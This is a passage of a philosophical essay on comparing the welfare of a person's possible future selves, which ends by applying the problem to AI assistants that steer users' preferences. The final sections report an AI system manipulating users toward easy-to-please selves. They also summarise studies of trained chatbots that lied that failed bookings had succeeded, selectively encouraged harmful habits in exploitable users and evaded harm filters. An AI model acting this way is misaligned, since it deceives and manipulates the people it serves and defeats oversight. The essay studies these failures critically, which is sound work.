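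Ahmed uses a more dramatic case to show how Alice can lose. On Monday, she expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday.

| When | Value of a Thursday unit, in Wednesday units | Trade Alice accepts | Wednesday | Thursday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | | | 60 | 60 |
| Monday | 0.8 | gives 20 on Wednesday for 30 on Thursday | 40 | 90 |
| Tuesday | 0.2 | gives 40 on Thursday for 10 on Wednesday | 50 | 50 |

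She accepts both trades willingly and ends up 10 units worse off on each day. Ahmed takes this as at least a reason to call her attitude irrational.

The argument assumes that Alice has the same pattern of impatience every day. Ahmed defends this by asking why the length of her past should affect her concern for her future. Pettigrew answers that days differ. If her first child is born on 1 September, she will remember that day vividly on 2 September, but she will remember little of an ordinary day in March. He admits that someone whose days are all alike could still be exploited.

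But Pettigrew denies that this makes her irrational, because anyone whose preferences change is in the same position. A person who prefers one musical in the morning and another in the afternoon might pay to get a ticket for the first, then pay again to swap it for a ticket to the second, which she could have had for nothing. She loses money only if someone makes her both offers, and no fixed set of preferences would have served her better in every situation. He thinks the only principled way to keep a person's weights fixed over a lifetime would be to make them equal, which would alienate her from her own decisions.

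Simone could fall into the same trap while the adoption agency deliberates. If she felt closer to C on Monday and to N on Tuesday, she might pay a fee to move savings into C's account and another to move them back. Pettigrew seems right that this wouldn't make her irrational, but his reply doesn't help the adviser decide whether to follow Monday's weights or Tuesday's.

### Which self is closer

Baumann doubts that closeness could settle Simone's choice about whether to have a child. He notes the well-known difficulty of ranking possible worlds by closeness without being arbitrary. He also argues that whichever option Simone chooses, choosing it makes that future seem closer to the present. If so, he concludes, closeness can't be a reason for deciding either way.

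The second point isn't decisive, because Simone could compare C and N with herself before she makes up her mind. The first is harder to avoid. Suppose C would keep 80 per cent of Simone's memories and 40 per cent of her values, and N would keep 60 per cent of her memories and 70 per cent of her values. If memories and values matter equally, N is closer to Simone, at 65 per cent to C's 60. If memories make up three quarters of connectedness, C is closer, at 70 per cent to N's 62.5. Parfit's argument doesn't establish which weighting is correct.

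Any mixture also counts against deep change, including change for the better. A bitter man who could become generous would have to give his generous self less weight than his bitter one. If the weights are 0.5 and 0.8, the more changed self must be at least 1.6 times as well off for the change to be worth making. If Simone already lives much as N would, the rule favours staying childless even before we consider how well off each future self would be.

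### Why unequal weights need a zero

"1.6 times as well off" makes sense only if the common scale has a meaningful zero. Simone's hypothetical choices put C's life at 0.76 and N's at 0.60 on N's scale, where 0 is just N's worst life. Suppose the adviser gives C a weight of 0.5 and N a weight of 0.8, then moves the zero up by 1.

| | C | N | Better life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Welfare | 0.76 | 0.60 | C |
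| Weighted welfare | 0.38 | 0.48 | N |
| Welfare after subtracting 1 | −0.24 | −0.40 | C |
| Weighted welfare after subtracting 1 | −0.12 | −0.32 | C |

C is ahead by 0.16 before weighting in both cases, but the weights reverse the order only in the first. The verdict changes when the zero passes one third on N's original scale. With equal weights, the adviser could put the zero anywhere without changing the verdict, as long as he moved it for both women.

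The natural zero is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Even if he could find that level, discounting would give strange results below it, because a lower weight makes a bad life count as less bad. If C and N would be equally miserable, then under the rule Simone should become whichever woman was less like her.

Moving the zero doesn't affect Pettigrew's calculation for Aneri, because the weights within each option add up to 1. Simone could do the same by giving the rest of the weight to her present self, 0.5 if she becomes C and 0.2 if she becomes N. Adding a constant to everyone's utilities would then raise both options equally. But suppose her present self values the two lives equally, at s on the common scale. C's option scores 0.38 + 0.5s and N's scores 0.48 + 0.2s, so C wins if s is above one third, the same tipping point as before. The choice now depends on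 Simone's present opinion instead of the position of the zero, and the adviser has to measure that opinion on the same scale as C's and N's welfare.

When Simone is only dividing her savings, the zeros don't affect the result. According to her answers, a step on C's scale is worth 0.7 of a step on N's. With equal importance weights, this gave C 33 per cent of the money. With importance weights of 0.5 for C and 0.8 for N, the effective weights are 0.35 and 0.8, and C's share falls to 16 per cent.

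### How connected people feel

The adviser might try to find the weights by asking Simone how connected she feels to each woman. Psychologists have found that these feelings are related to people's choices. Daniel Bartels and Lance Rips found that people discounted later rewards more steeply over periods in which they expected to change more. Bartels and Oleg Urminsky told some graduating students that leaving college would change who they were and told others that it would not. Those who expected to change were less willing to wait for a larger reward. Hal Hershfield and colleagues found that people who saw digitally aged images of themselves put more money towards retirement.

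These experiments concern successive selves, and other explanations of their results are possible. Podgorski notes that people may discount the future because they are unsure what they will enjoy. For example, a student who expects to change may take a smaller gift now because she doesn't know whether she will want the larger one later.

Even if felt connectedness does cause the discounting, people's ratings of it don't determine what the weights should be. If Simone marks her connection to C at 50 out of 100 and to N at 80, it doesn't follow that the weights should be 0.5 and 0.8, or even that they should differ. If a short text or an altered photograph can change how connected people feel, it could also change her ratings without changing how C or N would live. Podgorski allows that a common attitude may deserve some presumption of being rational, but a presumption in favour of discounting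 doesn't determine how much to discount.

The feeling could also be a poor guide to how Simone ought to treat the two women. Parfit considers a young man who saves too little because he feels little connection to himself in old age. Parfit thinks the young man may not be irrational, but still deplores the behaviour and suggests that perhaps we should call it morally wrong to impose a larger burden on the old man for a smaller benefit now. An adviser who turned Simone's feelings into weights could be just as unfair to whichever woman she found harder to imagine being.

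## Whether there is a correct weight, and how to decide without one

None of these methods has given the adviser a full set of weights. There may be a truth about how C's welfare compares with N's that he has no way of finding, in which case he can get the comparison wrong, and better evidence would make that less likely. Or there may be no such truth, in which case he can't get it wrong but still has to advise Simone.

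Because nobody can measure how one person's utility compares with another's, many economists have inferred that there is no truth about it. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, sums up the orthodox view as the claim that such comparisons are not empirically meaningful and "hence" impossible. List compares the problem with translation, where the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that two translations of a foreign language could conflict with each other and still fit everything its speakers say and do. In the same way, even the best evidence leaves comparisons between people *underdetermined*. They are *indeterminate* only if we also deny that there is any truth about them. The adviser has good reason to think that his evidence underdetermines the comparison between C and N, but he would need a separate argument to show that it is indeterminate.

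### Theories that presuppose the comparison

Bricker needs there to be a truth on this question, because his account of prudence rests on comparing possible selves. He begins with a simpler account, on which a man has lived prudently if no other life open to him would have been better by the preferences he actually ended up with. His counterexample is an imaginary pill that makes whoever takes it the miserable slave of a wicked master. The pill also makes him prefer whatever does happen to whatever might have happened, so on the simpler account he was perfectly prudent to take it.

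Bricker therefore has each possible self judge only the life that self would lead, and the prudent choice is the one that produces the most satisfied self. Suppose a philosopher's only job offer is in the Black Hills of Wyoming, and he would otherwise drive a taxi in New York. He hates the idea of country living, and would go on hating it as a taxi driver. But if he moved, he would soon prefer rodeos to symphonies. On Bricker's view he should move, because he would be far more satisfied with his life in Wyoming than with his life in New York.

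By the same reasoning, it seems, he should take a complacency pill that would make him completely satisfied with his life, whatever happens. Bricker considers giving all of a person's possible selves a say about each life, since most of them would despise the pill. But he sees no reason to care what they think, because they are "a pretty shabby lot", including one for every mistake the person might have made. Bricker answers instead that such a sharp break in preferences amounts to death, so the satisfied person would be somebody else. He also suspects survival comes in degrees. If so, moving to Wyoming or having a child would also be a partial loss of oneself, and the adviser would again need importance weights that depend on how much a person changes.

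All this assumes that we can match the zeros and units of the possible selves' utility functions. Bricker thinks this assumption is no more serious than the same assumption about successive selves, since a person can vary as much within one life as between possible lives. Bricker may be right about the amount of variation, but memory links successive selves in a way that it doesn't link C and N.

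Bykvist arrives at a similar theory by showing that two attractive principles conflict. One is that a life is good for someone if he would like it while leading it. The other is that one life is better for him than another if he would prefer it whichever of the two he led. Suppose his attitudes are as follows.

| Whose attitude | Towards life 1 | Towards life 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the self living life 1 | 0 | −2 |
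| the self living life 2 | 8 | 6 |

Both selves prefer life 1, so it should be better for him. But if he led life 1 he would be indifferent to it, and if he led life 2 he would like it. So only life 2 is good for him, and a life that isn't good can't be better than one that is. Bykvist keeps the principle that a life is good for him only if he would like it while leading it, and gives up the principle that a life is better for him if both selves prefer it. To compare the lives, we should compare his attitude to life 1 while leading it (0) with his attitude to life 2 while leading it (6), and ignore what each self thinks of the life he never led.

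In *Comments on Krister Bykvist ‘Prudence for Changing Selves’* (2007), Dennis McKerlie broadly accepts that prudence favours creating whichever self would have the higher welfare, but he questions what that welfare consists of. In one of Bykvist's cases, both possible selves would rather be married, but the married self would hate his life and the single self would love his. Bykvist takes it as obvious that the man should stay single. McKerlie suspects that this gives preferences between lives no weight against how much someone likes the life he has.

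Regret is one reason alternative future selves might deserve some weight. McKerlie describes a person who is satisfied with his career but deeply regrets never having written a book that did justice to his best ideas. Bykvist answers that the person's attitude to his life as a whole already takes the regret into account, so counting it separately would count it twice. This seems right if the adviser knows each woman's attitude to her whole life. Bykvist (2007) later concedes some of the other difficulties McKerlie raised, in *Comments on Dennis McKerlie's ‘Rational Choice, Changes in Values over Time’*.

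A more recent objection applies to successive selves. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, argues that if a young woman actually minds that she will own a certain ring in old age, this makes her worse off when young. But Moreno accepts that a counterfactual attitude, about how she would feel if she had the ring now, does not make her worse off. If Simone becomes C, N's life never happens, so ignoring C's opinion of that life is easier to defend than ignoring a young woman's opinion of her own old age.

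Bykvist sees nothing mysterious in comparing the attitudes of different possible selves, since people say things like "Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath" all the time. He adds that even if such comparisons failed, his theory would still rank a life that someone would like above one they would dislike or be indifferent to. This settles Bykvist's career and marriage cases, but not Simone's, since C and N both like their lives.

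### Baumann's argument that there is no fact

Baumann concludes that neither of Simone's options is better for her. He calls the problem metaphysical because she would have no basis for her choice even if she knew everything. He argues that satisfaction is relative to a range of options, and he also contrasts happiness with length. We can convert centimetres into inches because both measure the same independent property, but he thinks no such property underlies different people's degrees of happiness.

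But his objections to particular measures don't establish this, any more than two thermometers with different markings show that temperature doesn't exist. Anyone who believes, as Pettigrew does, that desires have real strengths already believes in an independent property.

Baumann considers whether a person's physical states could determine the correct weight. He objects that we might need facts about happiness to tell which physical states were relevant, and that the necessary knowledge is in any case far out of reach. The first objection is a real worry, but the second doesn't rule out a correct weight, since one could exist even if we couldn't know it.

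He says that he has no proof that rational choice is impossible in such cases. He also accepts that life as a mother and life without children would both be clearly better for Simone than life in a labour camp. So if N's life were made worse in small steps until she was as miserable as a prisoner, C would end up better off than N, and at some point the question of who is better off must begin to have an answer. This requires some facts about how C's scale relates to N's, and at most those facts leave a gap in the middle.

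Some philosophers would tell Simone that she may choose any option that no alternative beats. Baumann replies that C and N would disagree about which option is unbeaten. But if he is right that neither life is better, then neither beats the other, whatever C and N think, and the advice would permit both. Baumann himself says that someone who simply chooses one isn't acting irrationally.

### Partial comparability

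In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen described a position between full comparison of people's welfare and none, which he called *partial comparability*. His example was Nero, who supposedly played his fiddle with delight while Rome burned. We can say that the fire reduced the Romans' total welfare without knowing exactly how a unit of Nero's welfare compares with a unit of anyone else's. We only have to rule out the extreme ratios at which his delight would outweigh all their suffering.

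The adviser could treat C and N in the same way. He would work out which ratios of their weights, and which gaps between their zeros, were *admissible*, meaning not ruled out by anything he knew. He would rank one plan above another only if it was better on every admissible setting. If he thinks there is a true but hidden weight, he can take the range of admissible settings as a measure of his ignorance. Someone who agrees with Baumann can also accept that evidence narrows the range, but would add that even perfect evidence would never reduce it to a single setting.

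### A public standard of welfare

In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve looks for a standard that a state could use when its citizens disagree about what makes a life good. One candidate is the degree to which a person's life satisfies her considered preferences, including her preferences about which preferences to have. Voorhoeve tests it on Paul, a struggling artist. Judged by his present preferences, Paul's life scores 0.8, and life as a successful banker with a banker's tastes would score only 0.3. If he became that banker, he would rate his life at 1.

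If the state goes by the preferences Paul has at the time, becoming a banker raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. Whatever helped him to keep his love of art would then count for less than whatever turned him into a banker, although he now wants the opposite. If the state goes on using his present preferences, it will judge a contented banker by values he no longer holds. (The comparison of 0.8 with 1 also assumes the zero-one rule.)

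Voorhoeve doesn't think a compromise would work. Suppose Paul had an artist's preferences for thirty years and a banker's for ten, and the state averaged them over time. Evening classes in art appreciation would then count as improving the banker's welfare, even though he saw no value in them.

Voorhoeve proposes a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise, such as health, leisure, wealth, job satisfaction and the life one wants with family and friends. It would also include whatever enables people to keep or develop the values they want to have. The state would use the same list and weights for everyone. A government could then compare C with N without measuring anyone's desires. But C will probably do better on family and N on leisure, so the result would depend on the weights of those two goods, which the women disagree about. An official may need a neutral answer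 to that disagreement, but Simone's friend is trying to find out how well each woman would do by her own standards, which he can't learn from the list.

### Making a reason by committing

Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, gives Simone herself a larger role. Chang thinks that having a child and remaining childless are often *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. If the two lives were equally good, any slight improvement to one, such as adding a part-time nanny to C's life, would have to make it the better one. If it need not, the lives were not equal. It would also be unreasonable to choose between them by tossing a coin, though that might be reasonable for two equally good desserts.

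When options are on a par, the reasons a person already has don't settle the choice. According to Chang, she can then create a new reason by committing herself, for example to forming a bond with a child. After that, she has most reason to become a mother. She can't do this while her existing reasons favour one side. For example, if having a child would make her suicidal, no commitment would make it the right choice. People don't always commit, and may instead drift into parenthood because all their friends are having children, or pick one option for no reason.

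Baumann doesn't dispute this, but says he is concerned with choices based on reasons a person already has. Appealing to commitment also helps Simone more than her adviser, who can't commit on her behalf. Before he tells her that a commitment would settle the matter, he has to show that neither life is better, which takes at least a rough comparison. Commitment doesn't help either of them much with her savings, because the adoption agency could still turn her down after she commits to motherhood.

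### Deciding with a range of weights

If the evidence shows only that C's weight is between one and three times N's, the adviser can still give advice in some cases. At even odds, the flat near the school was a better purchase than the travel fund only if C's weight was more than 1.5 times N's. The evidence allows ratios above and below 1.5, so he can't recommend either. But if the flat were worse for N by 0.1 instead of 0.3, it would be the better choice whenever C's weight was more than half of N's. That is true across the whole range, so he could recommend the flat.

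If the adviser accepts only plans that are best for every admissible weight, he has no answer when Simone divides 100 between the two locked accounts, because the best split is 50/50 at a ratio of 1 and 90/10 at a ratio of 3. He can rule out splits outside that range, but he needs another rule to choose among the rest.

One such rule, which goes back to Leonard Savage, is to minimise the largest possible regret. A plan's regret is how far it falls short of the best plan for the true ratio. The table gives regret as the share of her savings that Simone could have thrown away and still done as well as the plan by dividing the rest correctly.

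| Savings for C / N | Regret if the ratio is 1 | Regret if the ratio is 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 / 50 | 0% | 20% |
| 60 / 40 | 1% | 13% |
| 72 / 28 | 5% | 5% |
| 80 / 20 | 10% | 2% |
| 90 / 10 | 20% | 0% |

At about 72/28, the regret is 5 per cent at both ends of the range and smaller in between, so this is the split to recommend. If the range were narrower, the choice of rule would hardly matter. For example, if the imagined study of adoption applicants narrowed the ratio to between 0.55 and 0.8, a split of 31/69 would keep Simone's regret below 1 per cent throughout that range.

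If the adviser measures regret in welfare instead of money, he must choose a unit, which affects the result. Holding N's weight at 1 and letting C's vary gives a split of 76/24, while holding C's at 1 and letting N's vary gives 71/29. The rule also depends only on the ends of the range, so raising the upper limit from 3 to 10 moves the split to 82/18, even if he thinks ratios above 3 are very unlikely.

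He also needs limits on the gap between the zeros to choose between the lives. Suppose again that C's life is at 0.8 and N's is at 0.6. With N's weight at 1, C's zero could be up to 0.5 above or below N's. C's welfare minus N's is then at least 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.3 and at most 2.4 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 2.3. Neither life is better across the whole range, but Simone could lose at most 0.3 by becoming C and at most 2.3 by becoming N, so the rule favours C. Most of that 2.3 comes from the possibility that C's weight is three times N's, so when little is known, minimising regret favours whichever woman might count for most.

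### Keeping options open

Simone might not have to divide her savings in advance. If a third account charged a fee on deposits but was open to either woman, whichever one existed later would get everything left after the fee. At a ratio of 1, this open account is better than any split between the locked ones as long as the fee is below 50 per cent. At a ratio of 3, the fee has to be below 37.5 per cent. So Simone should be willing to pay more than a third of her savings for flexibility, and the adviser can tell her this without knowing where in the range the true ratio lies.

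Delay could play the same part in the choice between lives. Chang suggests that a theory of rational choice could include a principle of waiting and seeing when an option would change someone's preferences, or of breaking the choice into smaller ones. Baumann makes the related point that when the options in a big decision seem exactly tied, the harm from putting it off may be small compared with the risk of choosing wrongly.

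But while Simone puts off having a child, she is living as a childless woman. After five more years she may be much closer to N, and the agency may have an age limit. Waiting also helps only if there is something to learn. If she takes small steps instead, each weekend looking after a friend's baby might make her keener on the next, and she could end up as C without ever having compared the two lives.

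### Bargaining between C and N

If the adviser can't find the weights, he might ask what C and N would agree to. The mathematician John Nash published a solution to bargaining problems in 1950 that looks ideal for this, because it requires no common scale. Each bargainer has a *disagreement point*, the utility she gets if they fail to agree, which we can write as d. Nash's solution is the agreement that makes this product as large as possible:

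(u_C − d_C) × (u_N − d_N)

Multiplying all of C's utilities by ten makes every product ten times as large, so the same agreement still has the largest product. Adding a constant to them makes no difference, because it cancels in the subtraction. So the solution doesn't depend on the unit or zero point of either woman's utility scale.

Suppose C and N bargain over the 100, and neither gets anything unless they agree. The product of their gains is √x × √(100 − x), which is largest at 50/50. The same split would win if C had ten times N's weight, or if the agency approved only one applicant in a hundred, because either change multiplies C's expected gain from every split by a constant, which doesn't affect where the product is largest. But few people would put half their savings aside for a one per cent chance. The adviser could correct for this by raising each gain to the power of that woman's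 probability. He could include importance weights in the same way, but he would still need a way to choose them.

The adviser would also have to decide what happens if C and N fail to agree. Two traders who fail to agree keep their own goods, but C and N have nothing to keep. Suppose that without a plan Simone would spend most of the money and put 36 into the travel account, because she already lives much as N would. N's disagreement point is then √36 = 6 and C's is 0, and the solution moves from an even split to about 24 for C and 76 for N. The adviser has avoided choosing a weight only by choosing a default, and this default favours N because she is more like Simone now.

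The choice between lives is harder to settle by bargaining, because each woman needs a payoff for the world in which she never exists. This number cancels in the savings case, where C's chance of existing is the same with or without an agreement, but not when the women are bargaining over which of them will exist. Suppose they can agree on a lottery that gives C a chance q of existing, and that each woman gets 0 if she never exists and 0 if they fail to agree. The product of their expected gains is 0.8q × 0.6(1 − q), which is largest when q is a half. They would therefore agree to toss a coin, even if N's life were worth only 0.01 to her. But failing to agree can't mean that neither woman exists, since Simone will become someone. If it means that she stays childless, C has nothing to offer N, who already has everything she could want from a deal.

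It is also unclear why the payoff for never existing should be 0. The adviser could use C's opinion of a childless life, which would be low, but Bykvist's theory doesn't count that opinion because N would be leading that life. Changing C's payoff in N's world from 0 to −0.8, with everything else the same, would raise her chance of existing under the agreement from a half to three quarters.

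## The risk that an AI favours the easily satisfied self

Simone's adviser can't change C or N to make either woman easier to please, and he only hears from Simone when she wants advice. An AI assistant that suggests what a person should watch, read and do every day for years has much more influence over who that person becomes. If its designers score it by how satisfied the user is, it can raise the score either by giving him more of what he wants or by turning him into someone who wants things that are easy to provide.

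### How a wrong weight leads to steering

Leo, an invented user, is learning the cello. If he keeps at it, he will become a musician who never plays as well as he would like, and his life will score 0.55 on his own 0-to-1 scale. But if his assistant suggests a video whenever he sits down to practise, he will slowly lose interest in the cello and become a contented viewer, whose life scores 0.95 on the scale he has by then. The wasted lessons and a few months of guilt from steering him this way count as a loss of 0.10.

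An assistant that treats the two scales as equal and maximises satisfaction will steer Leo, because steering scores 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 and leaving him alone scores 0.55. This is the zero-one rule, which favours people who can't imagine anything much better than what they have. If the viewer's effective weight is half the musician's, steering scores only 0.5 × 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.375, and the assistant should leave Leo alone. The two options score equally when the weight is about 0.68. Even with equal weights, the assistant should not steer if the viewer's zero is more than 0.30 below the musician's.

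As with C and N, we can't tell from records of behaviour which weight is right. Steering also makes the mistake harder to notice. Once Leo is a viewer, he will tell anyone who asks that he is happy, and nobody will be able to ask the musician he could have become. An engineer who checks the assistant's score will also see that it went up.

Estimating the weights from ratings or hypothetical choices would help, but an assistant that can choose among many selves will tend to pick one whose welfare it has overestimated. Suppose Leo could become any of ten people, each with a welfare of 0.60 on a true common scale. The assistant's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. On average, its highest estimate will be about 0.75. It would accept the 0.10 loss from turning Leo into the person with that estimate, who would be no better off than the others.

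### Arneson's pill and replaceable attachments

Philosophers have made a similar objection to theories of well-being. On a simple desire theory, a life goes better the more satisfied desires it contains. Richard Arneson objects that such a theory implies people should acquire desires that are easy to satisfy. In a 2006 paper he imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would replace all these desires with a taste for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. The pill would raise his lifetime satisfaction, so on the simple theory he should take it. John Rawls had complained that such theories reduce people to "bare persons", who would abandon any attachment for a more satisfying life.

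Arneson's example may seem convincing only because we look down on mindless work and television. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* therefore gives the man in the example a more respectable new life, in which he happily spends his days reading about science. It also stipulates that his old life was already very satisfying and that he would have no false beliefs in either life. The essay argues that if he would still rather keep his spouse, friends and bicycle, taking the pill could be worse for him.

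One reply is that people are often wrong about what is good for them. The essay answers that they usually go wrong by neglecting attitudes they have now or will have later, as when someone gives too little weight to how he will feel in old age. If Arneson refuses the pill, the attitudes it would have produced will never exist, so he has neglected nothing. This is a good answer for Arneson, who already has strong attachments, but it doesn't help Simone. Whichever woman she becomes, the other will never exist, so by this argument she will have neglected nothing.

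Another reply is that the pill would benefit Arneson, but we still should not manipulate him, either because a rule forbids manipulating people or because doing so destroys trust. The essay accepts that trust matters in practice, but argues that it is odd to forbid people, supposedly for Arneson's sake, from doing what would be best for him. A rule that only restrains the manipulator also gives nobody else a reason to stop him. These problems matter for a theory of Arneson's welfare, but less for the designers of Leo's assistant, who want to restrain the manipulator and could adopt such a rule without settling what is best for Leo.

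We could also deny that Arneson's old and new lives are comparable, as Baumann does with C's and N's, but then we would have no reason, for Arneson's sake, to prevent the change. Arneson accepts something like this when he says that if a friend swallowed the pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. That is hard to believe when the friend has just lost all interest in his family.

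The essay's solution is a *preference-affecting* view, which it traces to Brian Barry and others. On this view, it is good to satisfy preferences, but there is nothing good about creating a preference in order to satisfy it. Some versions count only the preferences people have now, while others count all the preferences that will exist whatever we choose. In Leo's case, neither gives the viewer any weight when the assistant is deciding whether to create him.

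The version that excludes only the preferences created by our choice treats Simone's two tasks differently. When the adoption agency decides whether she becomes a mother, C's wishes count in full, because the way Simone divides her savings doesn't affect whether C exists. When Simone decides for herself, neither C's love of her child nor N's love of her freedom counts, and she has only her present preferences to go on. This is a serious drawback if those preferences are weak. The view also struggles to explain why it seems good to help someone discover a hobby that he comes to love, even if none of his earlier preferences favoured it. And if it is bad to give a person a craving he can't satisfy, the view must explain why it isn't good to give him one that he can.

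A compromise would count new preferences but let the assistant steer people only if the gain in satisfaction passed a threshold. The essay rejects this as still imposing too much on people. The assistant would also need a common scale to measure the gain, so the threshold would protect Leo only against small errors in the weight.

### Eight objectives for an AI whose user can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Researchers often model an AI's task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step, the world is in a state s, the AI takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′. The reward function is fixed, and the AI tries to maximise the total reward.

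In a *Dynamic Reward* MDP, the reward for a step, R_θ(s, a, s′), also depends on the user's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything about him that affects his evaluations, such as his preferences, beliefs and emotions. Different selves can therefore score the same step differently. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no plan is best according to every self who could exist.

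In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first showing at −100 and, once converted, scores each further one at 100. The running total is −100, then 0, then 100, so converting him gives a positive total from the third showing onwards. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. The model alone may therefore not determine what the AI should do, just as the records of C and N don't determine their weights.

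Someone has to choose which self's reward function scores each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose. To apply them to Leo, suppose each of his possible selves also has an opinion of the other's life.

| Whose opinion | Life of music | Life of videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The musician | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| The viewer | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The next table treats each life as a single step and subtracts the 0.10 penalty for steering whoever is judging. The third column lists the conventions an AI needs in order to compare the selves' scores.

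| Objective | Whose preferences count | What the AI must fix | Does it steer Leo? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | Whoever exists at each step | Units and zeros | Yes |
| Final reward | The last self, who judges every step | Units and zeros | Yes |
| Initial reward | The present self, who judges every step | Nothing | No |
| Natural shifts | The selves he would probably have become without the AI | Units | Only if he would probably have become a viewer anyway |
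| Constrained real-time | Whoever exists, but the AI may not change how his preferences develop | Units | No |
| Myopic reward | The current self, for one step only | Nothing | No, because steering has an immediate cost |
| Privileged reward | One self chosen in advance | Nothing | Only if the designers chose the viewer |
| ParetoUD | Every self who could exist has a veto | Nothing | No, because the musician objects |

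Real-time reward gives equal effective weight to whichever selves exist, on whatever scale each self's scores use. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come closest to this objective, since each click comes from the user as he is at that moment. Final reward gives all the weight to the last self. This is appealing because people often judge things better in retrospect, but it gives an AI even more reason to steer a person, since the converted self also judges the steering. In Bob's case, converting him increases the reward even if there is only one step. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers resembles final reward, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that it may therefore reward flattery.

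Initial reward gives all the weight to the present self, which protects Leo but can harm others. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An AI that maximises his initial reward will encourage him to become one. Derek then hates his life, with a reward of −10 per step, and the AI goes on encouraging him because his new opinion has no weight. Initial reward can also lock a person in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and if he recovers by chance, it will convert him again. Asking for his preferences again may not help, since a locked-in Bob will ask to stay as he is.

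Natural shifts weights each self by the probability that the person would have become that self without the AI. If Leo had a probability p of becoming a viewer on his own, a life of videos scores 0.85p and a life of music scores 0.55 − 0.25p. Under this objective, the assistant should steer him towards videos if p is more than a half. The AI can't change these probabilities, so the zeros cancel, as they did when Simone divided her savings. They also cancel under the constrained objective.

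ParetoUD accepts a plan only if every self who could exist thinks it at least as good as having the AI do nothing. From those plans, it picks one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. Each self compares plans on his own scale, so the AI needs no weights. A plan that every self prefers to inaction also beats inaction under any set of positive weights. But one self's objection is enough to rule out a plan, even if nobody would want to become that self. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only acceptable plan. The constrained objective leads to the same result in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples. With ParetoUD, Leo's assistant could find him cheaper insurance, which both of his selves would welcome, but could do very little about the cello.

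Limiting how far ahead an AI plans removes any steering that takes many steps or raises its reward only after a long delay. But a myopic AI will still choose clickbait, which pleases people at once and makes them trust its recommendations less later. An AI that plans further ahead would take that loss of trust into account, but also the reward it could gain by steering. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for users who have two possible selves and cannot return to the first after changing. If the average real-time reward can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, an AI with a long enough horizon will always bring the change about.

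Leo's example shows why a large penalty for steering gives little protection. If he scores his life every month, the viewer scores 0.40 a month more than the musician, so even a one-off penalty of 10 would be offset after 25 months. In the long run only the weights and zeros matter, and with equal zeros the assistant will steer whenever the viewer's weight is more than 0.55/0.95, or about 0.58.

### What trained systems have done

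The best experimental evidence comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already been through safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users. After each round, Williams and colleagues updated the chatbot on the ratings and collected new conversations with it. They generated about 128,000 starting points for conversations in four settings: therapy, booking travel, advice about risky actions, and politics.

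Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned harmful ways to get good ratings. It encouraged simulated therapy patients to take drugs or steal if they said they wanted to. When a booking failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of users *gameable*, meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their bad habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An average over all users would hide this behaviour, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect it.

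Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before each update often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and began to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to spot. When Williams and colleagues had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Leo's assistant might likewise give a sincere-sounding explanation for every video.

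The setting closest to steering is advice about risky actions. The simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as smoking for the first time. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings in the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. It therefore learned to change what users did because they would be easier to please afterwards. But Williams and colleagues describe this setting as unrealistic, and they designed it so that users would enjoy the harmful action.

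In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks how users could resist an algorithm that tries to maximise the time they spend. The paper presents a mathematical model and uses no data from users. In the model, a person's deliberate side decides whether to engage with each item, and an impulsive side decides for how long. In one example, somebody at work wants calm music but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting and hard to turn off. He can teach the algorithm to play calm music by refusing the singer's songs, but he loses some enjoyment each time he refuses.

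When the tastes of other users make the singer the algorithm's best guess, refusing is worthwhile only if he looks far enough ahead:

steps of foresight > value of calm music ÷ (value of calm music − value of the singer)

If calm music is worth 1 to him and the singer 0.8, he needs to look more than 5 steps ahead. If the singer were worth 0.95, he would need to look more than 20 steps ahead. People with less foresight listen to whatever the algorithm plays, so it ends up training them. Shirali also shows that a button for signalling dislike would help, even if pressing it were a slight nuisance. If that nuisance were 0.05 on the same scale, and the singer's songs held him for twice as long as calm music, the threshold would fall from 5 steps to 3.25.

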